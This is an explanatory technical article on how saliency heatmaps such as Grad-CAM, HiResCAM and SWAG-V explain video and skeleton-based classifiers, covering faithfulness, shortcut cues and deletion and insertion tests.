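# Saliency-map explanations for video models: how they work, when the highlighted pixels or poses are spurious, and what restricting them to body joints achieves

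## Video classifiers, heatmaps and what people infer from them

A video classifier is a computer model that assigns a short recording to a category, such as "playing tennis", or gives it a grade, such as "low skill". Most are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples until the outputs come close to the labels. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular clip got its label, so developers often show a saliency map, or heatmap, beside the prediction. It scores each pixel, frame or body joint by its contribution to the prediction, and usually appears as a coloured overlay on the video. When the colour falls on the right part of the picture, people tend to conclude that the model works as intended, but that inference takes more steps than it seems to.

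### From clip to score

A video classifier takes in a clip as a stack of still frames, each a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values. Sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels come to about 2.4 million numbers. The model turns these into one score per category. A last step, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so that the results are positive and add up to one. People read the result for a category as the model's confidence in it. A grading model can work the same way, with grades as the categories.

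The main families of model differ in how they combine the pixels. A 3D convolutional network slides small filters across height, width and time. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge moving left, and the grid of its responses over all positions is called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so they respond to larger and longer patterns. A video transformer cuts the clip into small blocks, called tokens, and updates each token with information from others, using weights ("attention") computed from their content. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) lists the convolutional SlowFast and the transformer Video Swin among the models that now reach high accuracy on standard benchmarks. Full attention takes a lot of computation for long videos, because the amount grows with the square of the number of tokens. State-space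 models, a newer family, process the tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studies how to explain one of these, VideoMamba.

In a skeleton model, a separate pose estimator first finds the coordinates of body joints in every frame, and the classifier receives these coordinates instead of the pixels. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) treats each joint in each frame as a node in a graph. Edges connect adjacent joints in the body, such as the elbow and wrist, and connect each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer updates a joint's values from those of its neighbours in the graph, so information spreads along the limbs and through time. A softmax at the end gives the category scores. One of the paper's pose estimators finds 18 joints per person,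 with two coordinates and a confidence value for each. Sixteen frames of one person therefore come to 864 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the pixels, and these numbers leave out background details such as wallpaper.

### What a heatmap shows

One way to compute a heatmap is to measure how strongly the score would change in response to a tiny change in each part of the input (the score's gradient). Another is to blur or remove parts of the input and measure how the score changes. The most common method for images and video, Grad-CAM, combines gradients with a layer's feature maps. The paper that introduced it had more than 20,000 citations by the time of Müller's 2024 review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Grad-CAM is still used on recent video models. *TraCE* (2026) applies it to VideoMAE and InternVideo2 to show which region of a video goes with a given concept, though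 only for illustration.

Saliency scores can be assigned to things other than pixels, such as the joints in a skeleton model. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, describe a system that grades suturing from surgical video and scores whole frames, so its explanation identifies moments but not locations within the frame. Trędowicz and colleagues get both from one map by averaging the scores within each frame, with a correction for the frame's position, to produce a curve over time. Their scores are also signed, with red marking evidence for the category and blue marking evidence against it.

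A heatmap in any format is a claim about which parts of an input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heatmaps over text this way in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and the description also applies to video. The claim concerns one model, one clip and one category. Jacovi and Goldberg also note, without endorsing it, the assumption behind this style of explanation, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. That assumption fits movement poorly. If a model responds to the angle between thigh and trunk, then hip, knee and shoulder matter together, and a separate number for each cannot express the angle.

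### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is **faithful** if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on, and **plausible** if it matches what a human would expect or accept. An explanation can have either property without the other.

An invented example illustrates the four combinations. A rehabilitation clinic has a model that grades how well a patient stands up from a chair. A physiotherapist would watch the legs, but in the clinic's training videos the weaker patients often had a walking frame beside the chair, so a model could also learn to give low grades whenever it detects one.

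| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The grade depends on the knees, and the map marks the knees. | The grade depends on the walking frame, and the map marks the walking frame. |
| **Not faithful** | The grade depends on the walking frame, and the map marks the knees. | The grade depends on the knees, and the map marks the walking frame. |

A faithful map that highlights the walking frame is useful even though it looks wrong, because it exposes a fault in the model. If an unfaithful map highlighted the knees instead, users could find it plausible and miss the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes an explanation of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022)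 warns that in medicine, too, such an explanation may deceive users about how the model behaves.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers ask people directly or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes, compute how closely the model's highlights resemble those that humans marked. Kiyasseh and colleagues make this comparison with surgical video and call a close match "reliability", which is a kind of plausibility as the term is used here. Faithfulness can't be measured by comparison with human highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge it by eye either, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with the explanation does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when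 the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it made its decisions.

Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Perfect faithfulness is probably an unrealistic standard. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be identical to the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

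### Two kinds of spurious highlight

A highlight is **spurious** when it does not mark the judged behaviour. This can happen because the map misrepresents what the model used, or because the map correctly shows that the model relied on a shortcut. A **shortcut** is a cue, such as the walking frame, that predicts the label in the training data but is not the behaviour itself.

It is often impossible to tell from a heatmap alone whether the map misreports what the model uses or the model relies on a shortcut. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer for the category "playing tennis". In one clip, the heatmap highlighted the area around the moving racket. In another, it highlighted the court but not the players. They present the second clip as a limitation of Grad-CAM, but the heatmap could equally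 be an accurate picture of a model that recognises tennis by the court. A misreporting map calls for a better explanation method, while a shortcut calls for different training data or a different model.

In a well-known medical case, researchers trained many models to detect covid-19 from chest X-rays, and saliency maps highlighted features outside the lungs, which reviewers interpreted as a shortcut. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* cites the example of the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which staff generally use for sicker patients. It concludes that saliency maps are better at revealing that a model focuses on the wrong features than at explaining the model.

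### The argument from a well-placed heatmap

Now suppose that the map in the invented clinic lights up the knees on every clip the physiotherapist checks. The reasoning from there to trust in the model goes like this:

1. The score depended on the highlighted parts.
2. What the model took from those parts is the judged behaviour, and not something else found in the same place.
3. What holds for the clips inspected holds for the rest.

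Therefore the model judges the behaviour.

A heatmap shows only a location. It establishes at most the first premise, and only if it is faithful rather than merely plausible.

People do seem to infer that highlighted features matter to the model, at least with still images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that participants who saw saliency maps were more likely to mention the highlighted features and to suggest that these mattered for the outcome, while showing them the model's scores had no such effect. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance, but that they also commonly made no difference or even made it worse. Some of the studies she cites found that maps raised trust in the AI without improving the joint performance of person and model. When the task was to judge the image,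 maps usually helped only where the model was right. This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on the highlights whether or not the model is right, though other explanations are possible. Her review excluded video, so applying its findings to video is an extrapolation.

Conclusions drawn from a heatmap can have serious consequences. Surgeons may change their technique because of highlighted frames, and Kiyasseh and colleagues warn that misguided feedback can hinder surgeons' professional development. Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, trained a skeleton model on the spontaneous movements of infants at high risk of brain injury. Its predictions could affect which children get early follow-up. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, list sports analytics among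 the uses of activity recognition, and an athlete who works on whichever joint the map highlights would be relying on the same three premises.

The clinic's model may have based its score on the walking frame even though the explanation method highlighted the knees. This could happen if the method favoured the middle of the picture, since people who film a patient tend to centre the patient. Trędowicz and colleagues describe a possible distortion in time. One of VideoMamba's passes reads the clip backwards, so the first frame comes last, immediately before the point from which the classifier takes its answer. They note that reading order and the position of that point can affect how relevance spreads over the frames.

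People can also misread saliency maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment with networks trained on captioned pictures. The experimenters had independent evidence that the networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption, and they asked 50 people to judge from saliency maps which mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

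Even if the heatmap is faithful and the grade did depend on the pixels around the knees, the map does not show whether the model used the knees' movement. Those pixels contain the joint straightening under load, but also a knee brace or the hem of a hospital gown. A model that has learned to give low grades to braces can produce the same heatmap as one that follows the movement. Rudin argues more generally that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal how the network uses it. She illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and two nearly identical maps, one of the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. She objects to demonstrations that display only the map for the correct category, because anyone shown only the husky map would have found it convincing.

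Heatmaps are harder to interpret for video because the same region can contain both an object and its motion. Vasu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that recognises the action "put-down plate". The classifier might recognise the plate and predict the action from it, or recognise the downward movement and predict the object from that. An ordinary heatmap does not distinguish these cases, but the two kinds of model fail in different situations. A model that relies on the plate goes wrong when a hand covers it, and one that relies on the movement goes wrong when someone lowers a different object.

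A heatmap is usually called a local explanation, a term Kundu and colleagues also use, because it concerns a single prediction and doesn't show how the model behaves overall. The physiotherapist may have checked twelve recordings, all of patients in shorts. If a long skirt hides a patient's knees, the same model might rely on the walking frame instead. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) explains why a sample of maps is weak evidence about the whole model. A gradient-based map describes a straight-line approximation of the model's behaviour close to one input, and the map may look quite different for another input that seems very similar. Generalising reliably could take a huge number of maps, and each would have to be trustworthy. A reviewer can at least scan many maps of still images side by side, but Saha and colleagues observe that going through video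 clips one at a time becomes impractical.

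## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for a video clip

Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, builds its heatmap from the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. It averages the gradients of the class score over each map to estimate how strongly the score depends on that map. It then uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the method for still images in *Grad-CAM*, and the video versions add a time axis. Two of these steps can make the heatmap misleading. Averaging the gradients can highlight places that contributed nothing to the score, though only in some networks. Enlarging the map spreads a few values over the whole clip, which affects nearly every video network.

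### The calculation for a still image

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an older method described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM needs a network that averages each feature map from the last convolutional layer into a single number (global average pooling) and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers. CAM applies the same weights to the feature maps before the averaging, which gives a class score for every position. Researchers have to rebuild and retrain any other network before they can use CAM on it. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the classification error of VGG-16, an image classifier, by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of the fixed weights, so it works on a trained convolutional network without rebuilding or retraining it.

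The calculation goes like this:

1. Run the picture through the network and take the score $y^c$ for the class $c$, before the softmax. (The softmax makes the confidence in one class depend on the scores of all the others, so a gradient taken after it would mix them in.)

2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every value in the chosen layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, then $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes slightly.

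3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ positions of the feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, and set every negative result to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the picture by interpolation. Common practice also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

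Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which typically takes at most a tenth of the computation needed to cover patches of the picture one at a time. The score can be a class score or any other output with a gradient, such as the response to a concept in *TraCE*.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because deep layers respond to meaningful features such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, lose information about position. They dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without that step.

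Removing negative values and rescaling both discard information a user might want. If the walking frame in the rehabilitation clinic lowers a patient's score for the grade "stands up well", the heatmap for that grade leaves the walking frame blank, just as it would a bare wall that had no effect on the score. Rescaling gives the brightest place the full colour however weak the evidence was, so two equally bright heatmaps can come from very different amounts of evidence.

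### Adding the time axis

The feature maps of a 3D convolutional network have a time axis as well as height and width, so each value has a third index, $A^k_{ijt}$. The simplest video version of Grad-CAM computes a single weight for each feature map by averaging the gradients over all positions and time steps, and applies that weight to the whole clip.

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, instead give each feature map a separate weight at every time step, and average over space only:

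$$L^c_{ijt} = \sum_k w^c_{kt}A^k_{ijt}, \qquad w^c_{kt} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ijt}}$$

They too keep only the positive values of the sum. They use the method to compare two types of video network, which is covered in the later discussion of appearance and motion.

The two versions can produce completely different heatmaps. Suppose a feature map responds to an outstretched hand, which raises the score for "picking something up" early in the clip but lowers it late in the clip. If the gradient is 1 everywhere at the first of two time steps and −1 everywhere at the second, a single weight for the clip averages to 0, and the hand disappears from the heatmap. With a separate weight for each time step, the heatmap highlights the hand in the first half of the clip but not the second, which reflects what the network computed much better. If a paper reports only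 "Grad-CAM" for a video model, readers can't tell which version it used.

### What averaging does to the map

Even with separate weights for each time step, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over space. For example, a feature map might have two positions, one on a tennis player and one on the court, with a value of 4 at both. The score depends only on the value at the player, so the gradient is 1 at the player and 0 at the court. The average is 0.5.

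| | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM: activation × 0.5 | HiResCAM: activation × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Court** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM colours both places equally, though the court contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM as the remedy. It leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

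$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

A single weight can strengthen or weaken a feature map's pattern, or reverse its sign, but it can't change the pattern. Each feature map's contribution to a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore shows where the filter responded, whether or not the response there affected the model's score. Averaging the gradients can also hide regions that did affect the score. If the gradient at the court were −1, the average would be 0 and the feature map would add nothing to the heatmap, even at the player, whereas HiResCAM would give 4 at the player and −4 at the court.

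Draelos and Carin claim that HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations the model used, and they prove it under two conditions. The feature maps must come from the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer must turn them into class scores. Such a layer computes

$$s = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$$

The gradient of $s$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$, so the products that HiResCAM computes are the terms that the network adds to the constant $b$ to get the score. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, or if the feature maps come from an earlier layer, the gradient at one position can depend on the values at others, and the products may not add up to the score. Draelos and Carin accept that neither method has a guarantee in these cases, and they know of no gradient-based method that has one for arbitrary networks.

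The proof doesn't show how much the averaging matters in practice. Draelos and Carin trained two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They had altered both networks to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's in every category, so the methods differ in trained networks and not just in invented examples. The error of exactly 0 that the paper reports for HiResCAM, as a test of correctness, follows from the proof and isn't an independent measurement.

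Forty-two paid crowd workers also compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of image and category, without knowing which method had made each map. For most categories, they found the Grad-CAM highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. In 71% of the answers about dogs, workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, and in 14% the HiResCAM one. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% in one network, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the other). Grad-CAM's maps therefore looked more plausible even though it is the less faithful method, and anyone choosing between the two by eye would probably have chosen wrongly.

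Averaging can also make a sound model seem to rely on the wrong regions. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans with two kinds of lung abnormality where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scans, highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might look for a shortcut that the model wasn't using. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

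Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) give more direct evidence in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained an image classifier whose design prevented it from using the lower part of the picture, yet the heatmaps had positive scores there. They found that most methods of the CAM family can make this mistake. It can happen, for example, when the filters respond to a place but the rest of the network ignores the response, as with the tennis court in the table.

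### When the averaging does no harm

Global average pooling removes the fault. In a network that pools each feature map and then applies one linear layer, the score is

$$s = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + b$$

and the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position of feature map $k$. Averaging a set of equal numbers changes nothing. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map, and it is also the CAM map once rescaling has removed the factor $1/Z$.

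Suppose such a network, in the tennis example, averages the player's 4 and the court's 4 and multiplies the result by 1. The gradient is then 0.5 at both places. Grad-CAM again gives both places a value of 2, but this time that is correct, because the court supplied half of the score.

Several standard video networks end in layers that make averaging the gradients harmless. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced R(2+1)D, which splits each 3D filter into a filter over space and a filter over time. It ends with an average over the entire clip and one fully connected layer. The gradient is therefore the same at every place and time, so one weight for the whole clip gives the same heatmap as a separate weight for each time step. C3D, an older video network, ends with more than one fully connected layer, so averaging the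 gradients could still distort its heatmap, and HiResCAM offers no guarantee for it either.

### Ninety-eight values for 200,000 pixels

R(2+1)D does not have the averaging fault, but its heatmaps are very coarse. Tran and colleagues give the network frames of 112 × 112 pixels. The first layer halves the height and width, and three later layers each halve the height, width and number of time steps. For a clip of 16 frames, the last feature maps therefore have only 2 × 7 × 7 cells. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues report the same size for this network in *SWAG-V*.

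That makes 98 values. The clip has 16 × 112 × 112 = 200,704 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels over eight frames. A patient who fills the height of the picture is seven cells tall, and a knee can easily share a cell with the walking frame beside it.

Such a heatmap cannot single out a frame, because at each of the 49 places it has only one value for the first half of the clip and one for the second. Interpolation turns these into 16 frames whose colours change gradually, which can look as though the heatmap is tracking a movement. With linear interpolation, though, each spot can only brighten steadily, fade steadily or stay the same, so it cannot brighten as the patient's knees take the weight and then fade again.

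How long eight frames last depends on how the video is sampled. At 25 consecutive frames per second, they last about a third of a second. Mänttäri and colleagues spread 16 frames over whole recordings, the longest of which last almost ten seconds, so eight frames can cover nearly five seconds. Their 3D network, I3D, normally shrinks the time axis to an eighth of its length. To get finer maps, they changed the network to shrink it only to half, which leaves eight time steps for 16 frames, and trained the altered network from scratch. This works for research on network types, but it doesn't help a clinic inspect a model it already has.

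Grad-CAM can also use an earlier layer. The second-to-last group of layers in R(2+1)D has 4 × 14 × 14 = 784 cells for the same clip. But Selvaraju and colleagues found, in image networks of a similar design, that Grad-CAM was much worse at telling classes apart in earlier layers. In addition, the algebra that makes Grad-CAM exact holds only for the last convolutional layer.

A cell in the heatmap can also respond to evidence far from its own position. Every convolutional layer computes each value from a neighbourhood in the layer below, so the region of the clip that can affect a value grows with each layer. Based on the filter sizes and strides of the 18-layer version of R(2+1)D, a value in the last convolutional layer can depend on a region about 219 pixels wide, 219 pixels tall and 109 frames long, which is bigger than the clip. A cell in the middle of the map can respond to any pixel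 in any frame, so a highlight over the patient's knees may be partly due to the walking frame at the edge of the picture. Pixels near the cell usually have more influence than distant ones, but Grad-CAM doesn't measure how much more.

This limits the proof for HiResCAM, because its guarantee covers cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels a user looks at. Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That seems fair as a rule of thumb, but it is an assumption about the network that the proof does not cover.

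Hartley and colleagues measured how well heatmaps located the action in 10,704 clips of 16 frames. They turned each heatmap into a box per frame, and counted the clip as correct if the boxes overlapped the hand-drawn ones by more than half on average. On C3D, Grad-CAM failed on more than 90% of clips, while a dummy heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the picture failed on about 88%. Hartley and colleagues suspect that stretching the map over time caused these failures, since the highlight cannot keep up with a moving person. A poor score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the network may have relied on something outside the box, but it does make these maps unsuitable for locating the action within a frame.

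### Variants made for video

Unlike Grad-CAM, the method in *Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues) takes its weights directly from the final fully connected layer, as CAM does. It discards feature maps whose weight falls below a threshold, then enlarges the result in space and time with a smooth curve (a spline). Apart from the threshold, this is CAM with a time axis, so on R(2+1)D it should agree closely with Grad-CAM. Hartley and colleagues got identical scores for the two methods in tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels.

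Stergiou and colleagues support their method only with pictures. In a tai chi clip, the highlights were strong during a backward step and a left-hand movement, and weak during the forward step in between. They conclude that some parts of the movement were more informative to the network than others. They may be right, but the timing and position of the highlights in the enlarged map are as doubtful as in any other map from the last layer.

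Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, change how the gradients become a weight. They were concerned with objects that appear several times in a picture or that excite only a few cells. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells respond at 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the small patterns almost vanish. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients,

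$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

where $Y^c$ is the exponential of the class score. Ideally the coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ would give all three patterns the same weight. In practice the method computes them from the gradient $g$ of the class score at each cell, as $g^2/(2g^2 + g^3\sum A)$, with the sum running over the whole feature map.

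Grad-CAM++ still uses one weight per feature map, so it has the same averaging fault. In the tennis example, the coefficient at the player is 1/(2 + 8) = 0.1, and the court's gradient of 0 adds nothing to the weight. Grad-CAM++ then multiplies the activations at the player and the court by the same weight, so both again get equal colour.

On networks with global average pooling, Grad-CAM++ moves away from the correct weights, which are the $w_k$ that the network itself uses. Putting the constant gradient $w_k/Z$ into its formula gives each feature map a weight proportional to $w_k/(2 + w_k\bar{A}_k)$, where $\bar{A}_k$ is the map's average activation. Feature maps that contribute a lot to the score therefore count for less than they should, and those with negative weights are dropped.

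The evidence in favour of Grad-CAM++ on video comes from tests on the C3D network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each of 3,000 sports videos by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stayed visible, and measured the network's confidence again. It fell by an average of 59.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 95.3% with Grad-CAM. However, this measure favours any method that highlights more of the picture, because more of the video stays visible. In the deletion and insertion tests by Hartley and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM on C3D and slightly worse on R(2+1)D, which is consistent with the algebra.

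Hartley and colleagues' SWAG-V carries the gradient all the way back to the pixels instead of using feature maps. It uses guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative values on the way. Gradients for single pixels look like noise, so SWAG-V divides the clip into about 120 superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similarly coloured pixels that extend over several frames. Each patch gets the average gradient of its pixels. Another version also uses the gradients to form the patches. The heatmap needs no enlarging, and a patch can follow a leg as it moves. On R(2+1)D, SWAG-V failed to locate the action in about 70% to 73% of clips, depending on the version, compared with 85% to 87% for Grad-CAM. It takes up to about 0.7 seconds per clip, compared with 0.15 for Grad-CAM.

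Some of that advantage would exist whatever the model did, because superpixels follow the outlines of objects by construction. The gradients are also a weak point. Draelos and Carin cite research in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructed the input image and gave convincing maps even for networks with random weights. SWAG-V's maps are sharper than Grad-CAM's, but that isn't evidence that they are more faithful to the model.

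### Tokens in place of feature maps

A video transformer has no filters sliding over the clip in its main layers. After each layer it has a grid of tokens, each of which is a list of several hundred numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, programmers take the number at one fixed place in every token's list and arrange these numbers by the tokens' positions in the clip. The result is a grid that serves as a feature map, and there is one such grid for each place in the list. The gradients, weights and sums then work as before. (In a graph network for skeletons, the cells are joints at moments in time.)

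A transformer's grid is often finer than a convolutional network's. If a transformer cuts 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels into blocks of two frames by 16 by 16 pixels, it has 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, with eight time steps where R(2+1)D has two. However, each token is tied less closely to its place in the clip, because attention mixes information between tokens. By the last layer, the token for a block showing the patient's knee may contain a good deal of information about the rest of the room.

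Feature maps in a convolutional network usually contain no negative values, because the network sets them to zero, but token values can be negative. A negative token value multiplied by a negative weight produces a positive highlight, so bright colour may mark a place where the response was unusually low.

How the network ends matters as much for transformers as for convolutional networks. Some transformers average all the tokens and apply a linear layer, so the algebra of CAM holds again at that point. Others predict from one extra token that has no position in the clip. The score then depends only on that token in the last layer's output, so the gradients at all the other tokens are zero and Grad-CAM returns an empty map. To get a map that isn't empty, users have to pick an earlier layer, where the algebra of CAM is no longer exact.

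## Testing whether a heatmap reports what the model used

The argument from a well-placed heatmap assumes that the score depended on the highlighted parts. Looking at the heatmap can't confirm this, so researchers change something and measure the effect. They may remove the highlighted parts and see whether the model's confidence falls, or replace the learned weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes. They can also train a model to rely on a cue they chose and see whether the heatmap marks it. These tests can expose bad heatmaps, but passing them is weaker evidence that a heatmap is accurate than it seems.

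### Deletion and insertion

If the model's confidence depended on the highlighted parts, removing them should lower it. A deletion test removes the most highlighted parts of the clip first and measures the model's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts from a degraded clip, such as a heavily blurred one, and restores the most highlighted parts first. Vasu and colleagues credit both tests to a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko.

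Suppose a model is 0.9 confident that a clip shows tennis, and the picture is divided into three equal parts. The heatmap ranks the part with the racket first, the part with the court second and the part with the spectators last.

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | One third | Two thirds | Everything | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The map's order** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
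| **A random order** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The area is the average confidence over the whole removal, with straight lines drawn between the measurements. In the map's order, the averages for the three steps are 0.7, 0.35 and 0.15, so the area is 0.40. A lower area is better, but 0.40 means little by itself. The evidence for the map is that its area is lower than the random order's. A real test would average over many random orders.

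If the random order happened to be the reverse of the map's (spectators, court, racket), only the racket would be left after two removals. An insertion test that follows the map's order produces the same clip after adding its first part. Inserting parts in one order produces the same clips as deleting them in the opposite order, as long as both tests use the same replacement for missing parts. Insertion in the map's order therefore gives scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with an area of 0.63, where higher is better. Deletion measures whether the prediction needs the top-ranked parts, while insertion measures whether those parts are enough for it.

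These are different properties, so a correct map can do well on one test and badly on the other. If either the racket or the court is enough to keep the confidence at 0.9, removing the racket alone doesn't lower it, and the deletion area is 0.50 and the insertion area 0.77. If the model needs both, the same ranking gets a deletion area of 0.23 and an insertion area of 0.50. In both cases, the map correctly ranks the racket and the court above the spectators. Researchers can use the scores to rank explanation methods on one model, but not to show that one model has better explanations than another.

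### What replaces the removed parts

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing part of a clip means replacing it with something else. The result may look unlike anything in the training data, and confidence may fall because the clip is strange rather than because evidence is missing. A measurement by Vasu and colleagues suggests how big this effect can be. When they fed complete clips at 512 by 512 pixels to classifiers trained on 224 by 224 frames, confidence dropped from 0.855 to 0.215, although nothing had been removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) raises the same objection to tests that cut words from a language model's input.

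Researchers try to limit the problem by choosing a mild replacement. Vasu and colleagues prefer a heavy blur to black or average-coloured pixels, because a blurred region keeps its coarse layout and stays closer to the training clips. They replace a removed frame with a copy of the nearest frame they kept, which stops the movement but leaves the scene unchanged. They argue that shuffling the frames would create movements that never happened and blending them would leave ghost images.

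The choice of replacement also affects the deletion score. Suppose a model recognises tennis by the flat green of the court. Blurring the court hardly changes it, so the model's confidence stays high and a map that correctly marks the court gets a poor score. Black pixels would remove the colour, but they would add a hard-edged shape that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Freezing the frames would leave the court visible, so it would test only how much the model relies on movement. Deletion scores from two papers may therefore measure different things, and readers need to know which replacement each paper used before comparing them.

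### Why insertion favours large maps

Some explanation methods produce a mask, which marks each part of a clip as either important or unimportant. Vasu and colleagues prove that the insertion test favours larger masks under certain assumptions. Suppose that one mask covers a share $a_1$ of the clip and another covers a larger share $a_2$. The assumptions are:

- The smaller mask lies inside the larger one, and both rank the parts they share in the same order.
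- Parts outside a mask add nothing to the confidence until the whole clip is back.
- While the test restores the larger mask's extra parts, the confidence rises at a rate of at least $\sigma$.

The areas under the two insertion curves then differ by

$$\text{AUC}_2 - \text{AUC}_1 \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2 - a_1)^2$$

The proof compares the two masks' curves, which are identical until the test has restored the smaller mask. After that, the smaller mask's curve is flat, while the larger mask's curve rises until $a_2$. The gap between them contains a triangle with width $a_2 - a_1$ and height $\sigma(a_2 - a_1)$. If the masks cover 10% and 50% of the clip and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the larger mask scores at least 0.04 higher. Deletion scores the two masks equally if the smaller one already covers all the evidence, because the confidence reaches its minimum before the test removes the larger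 mask's extra parts.

The assumptions are hard to reconcile. Restoring the extra parts raises the confidence in the larger mask's run, but restoring the same parts later in the smaller mask's run must not raise it until the clip is complete. A real model seems unlikely to behave this way. Vasu and colleagues call the conditions idealised and note that the effect does not arise in the same form for continuous saliency maps, which give the parts many different values. Grad-CAM maps are continuous where they are positive, but all the places Grad-CAM sets to zero share the lowest rank, so part of the effect may remain.

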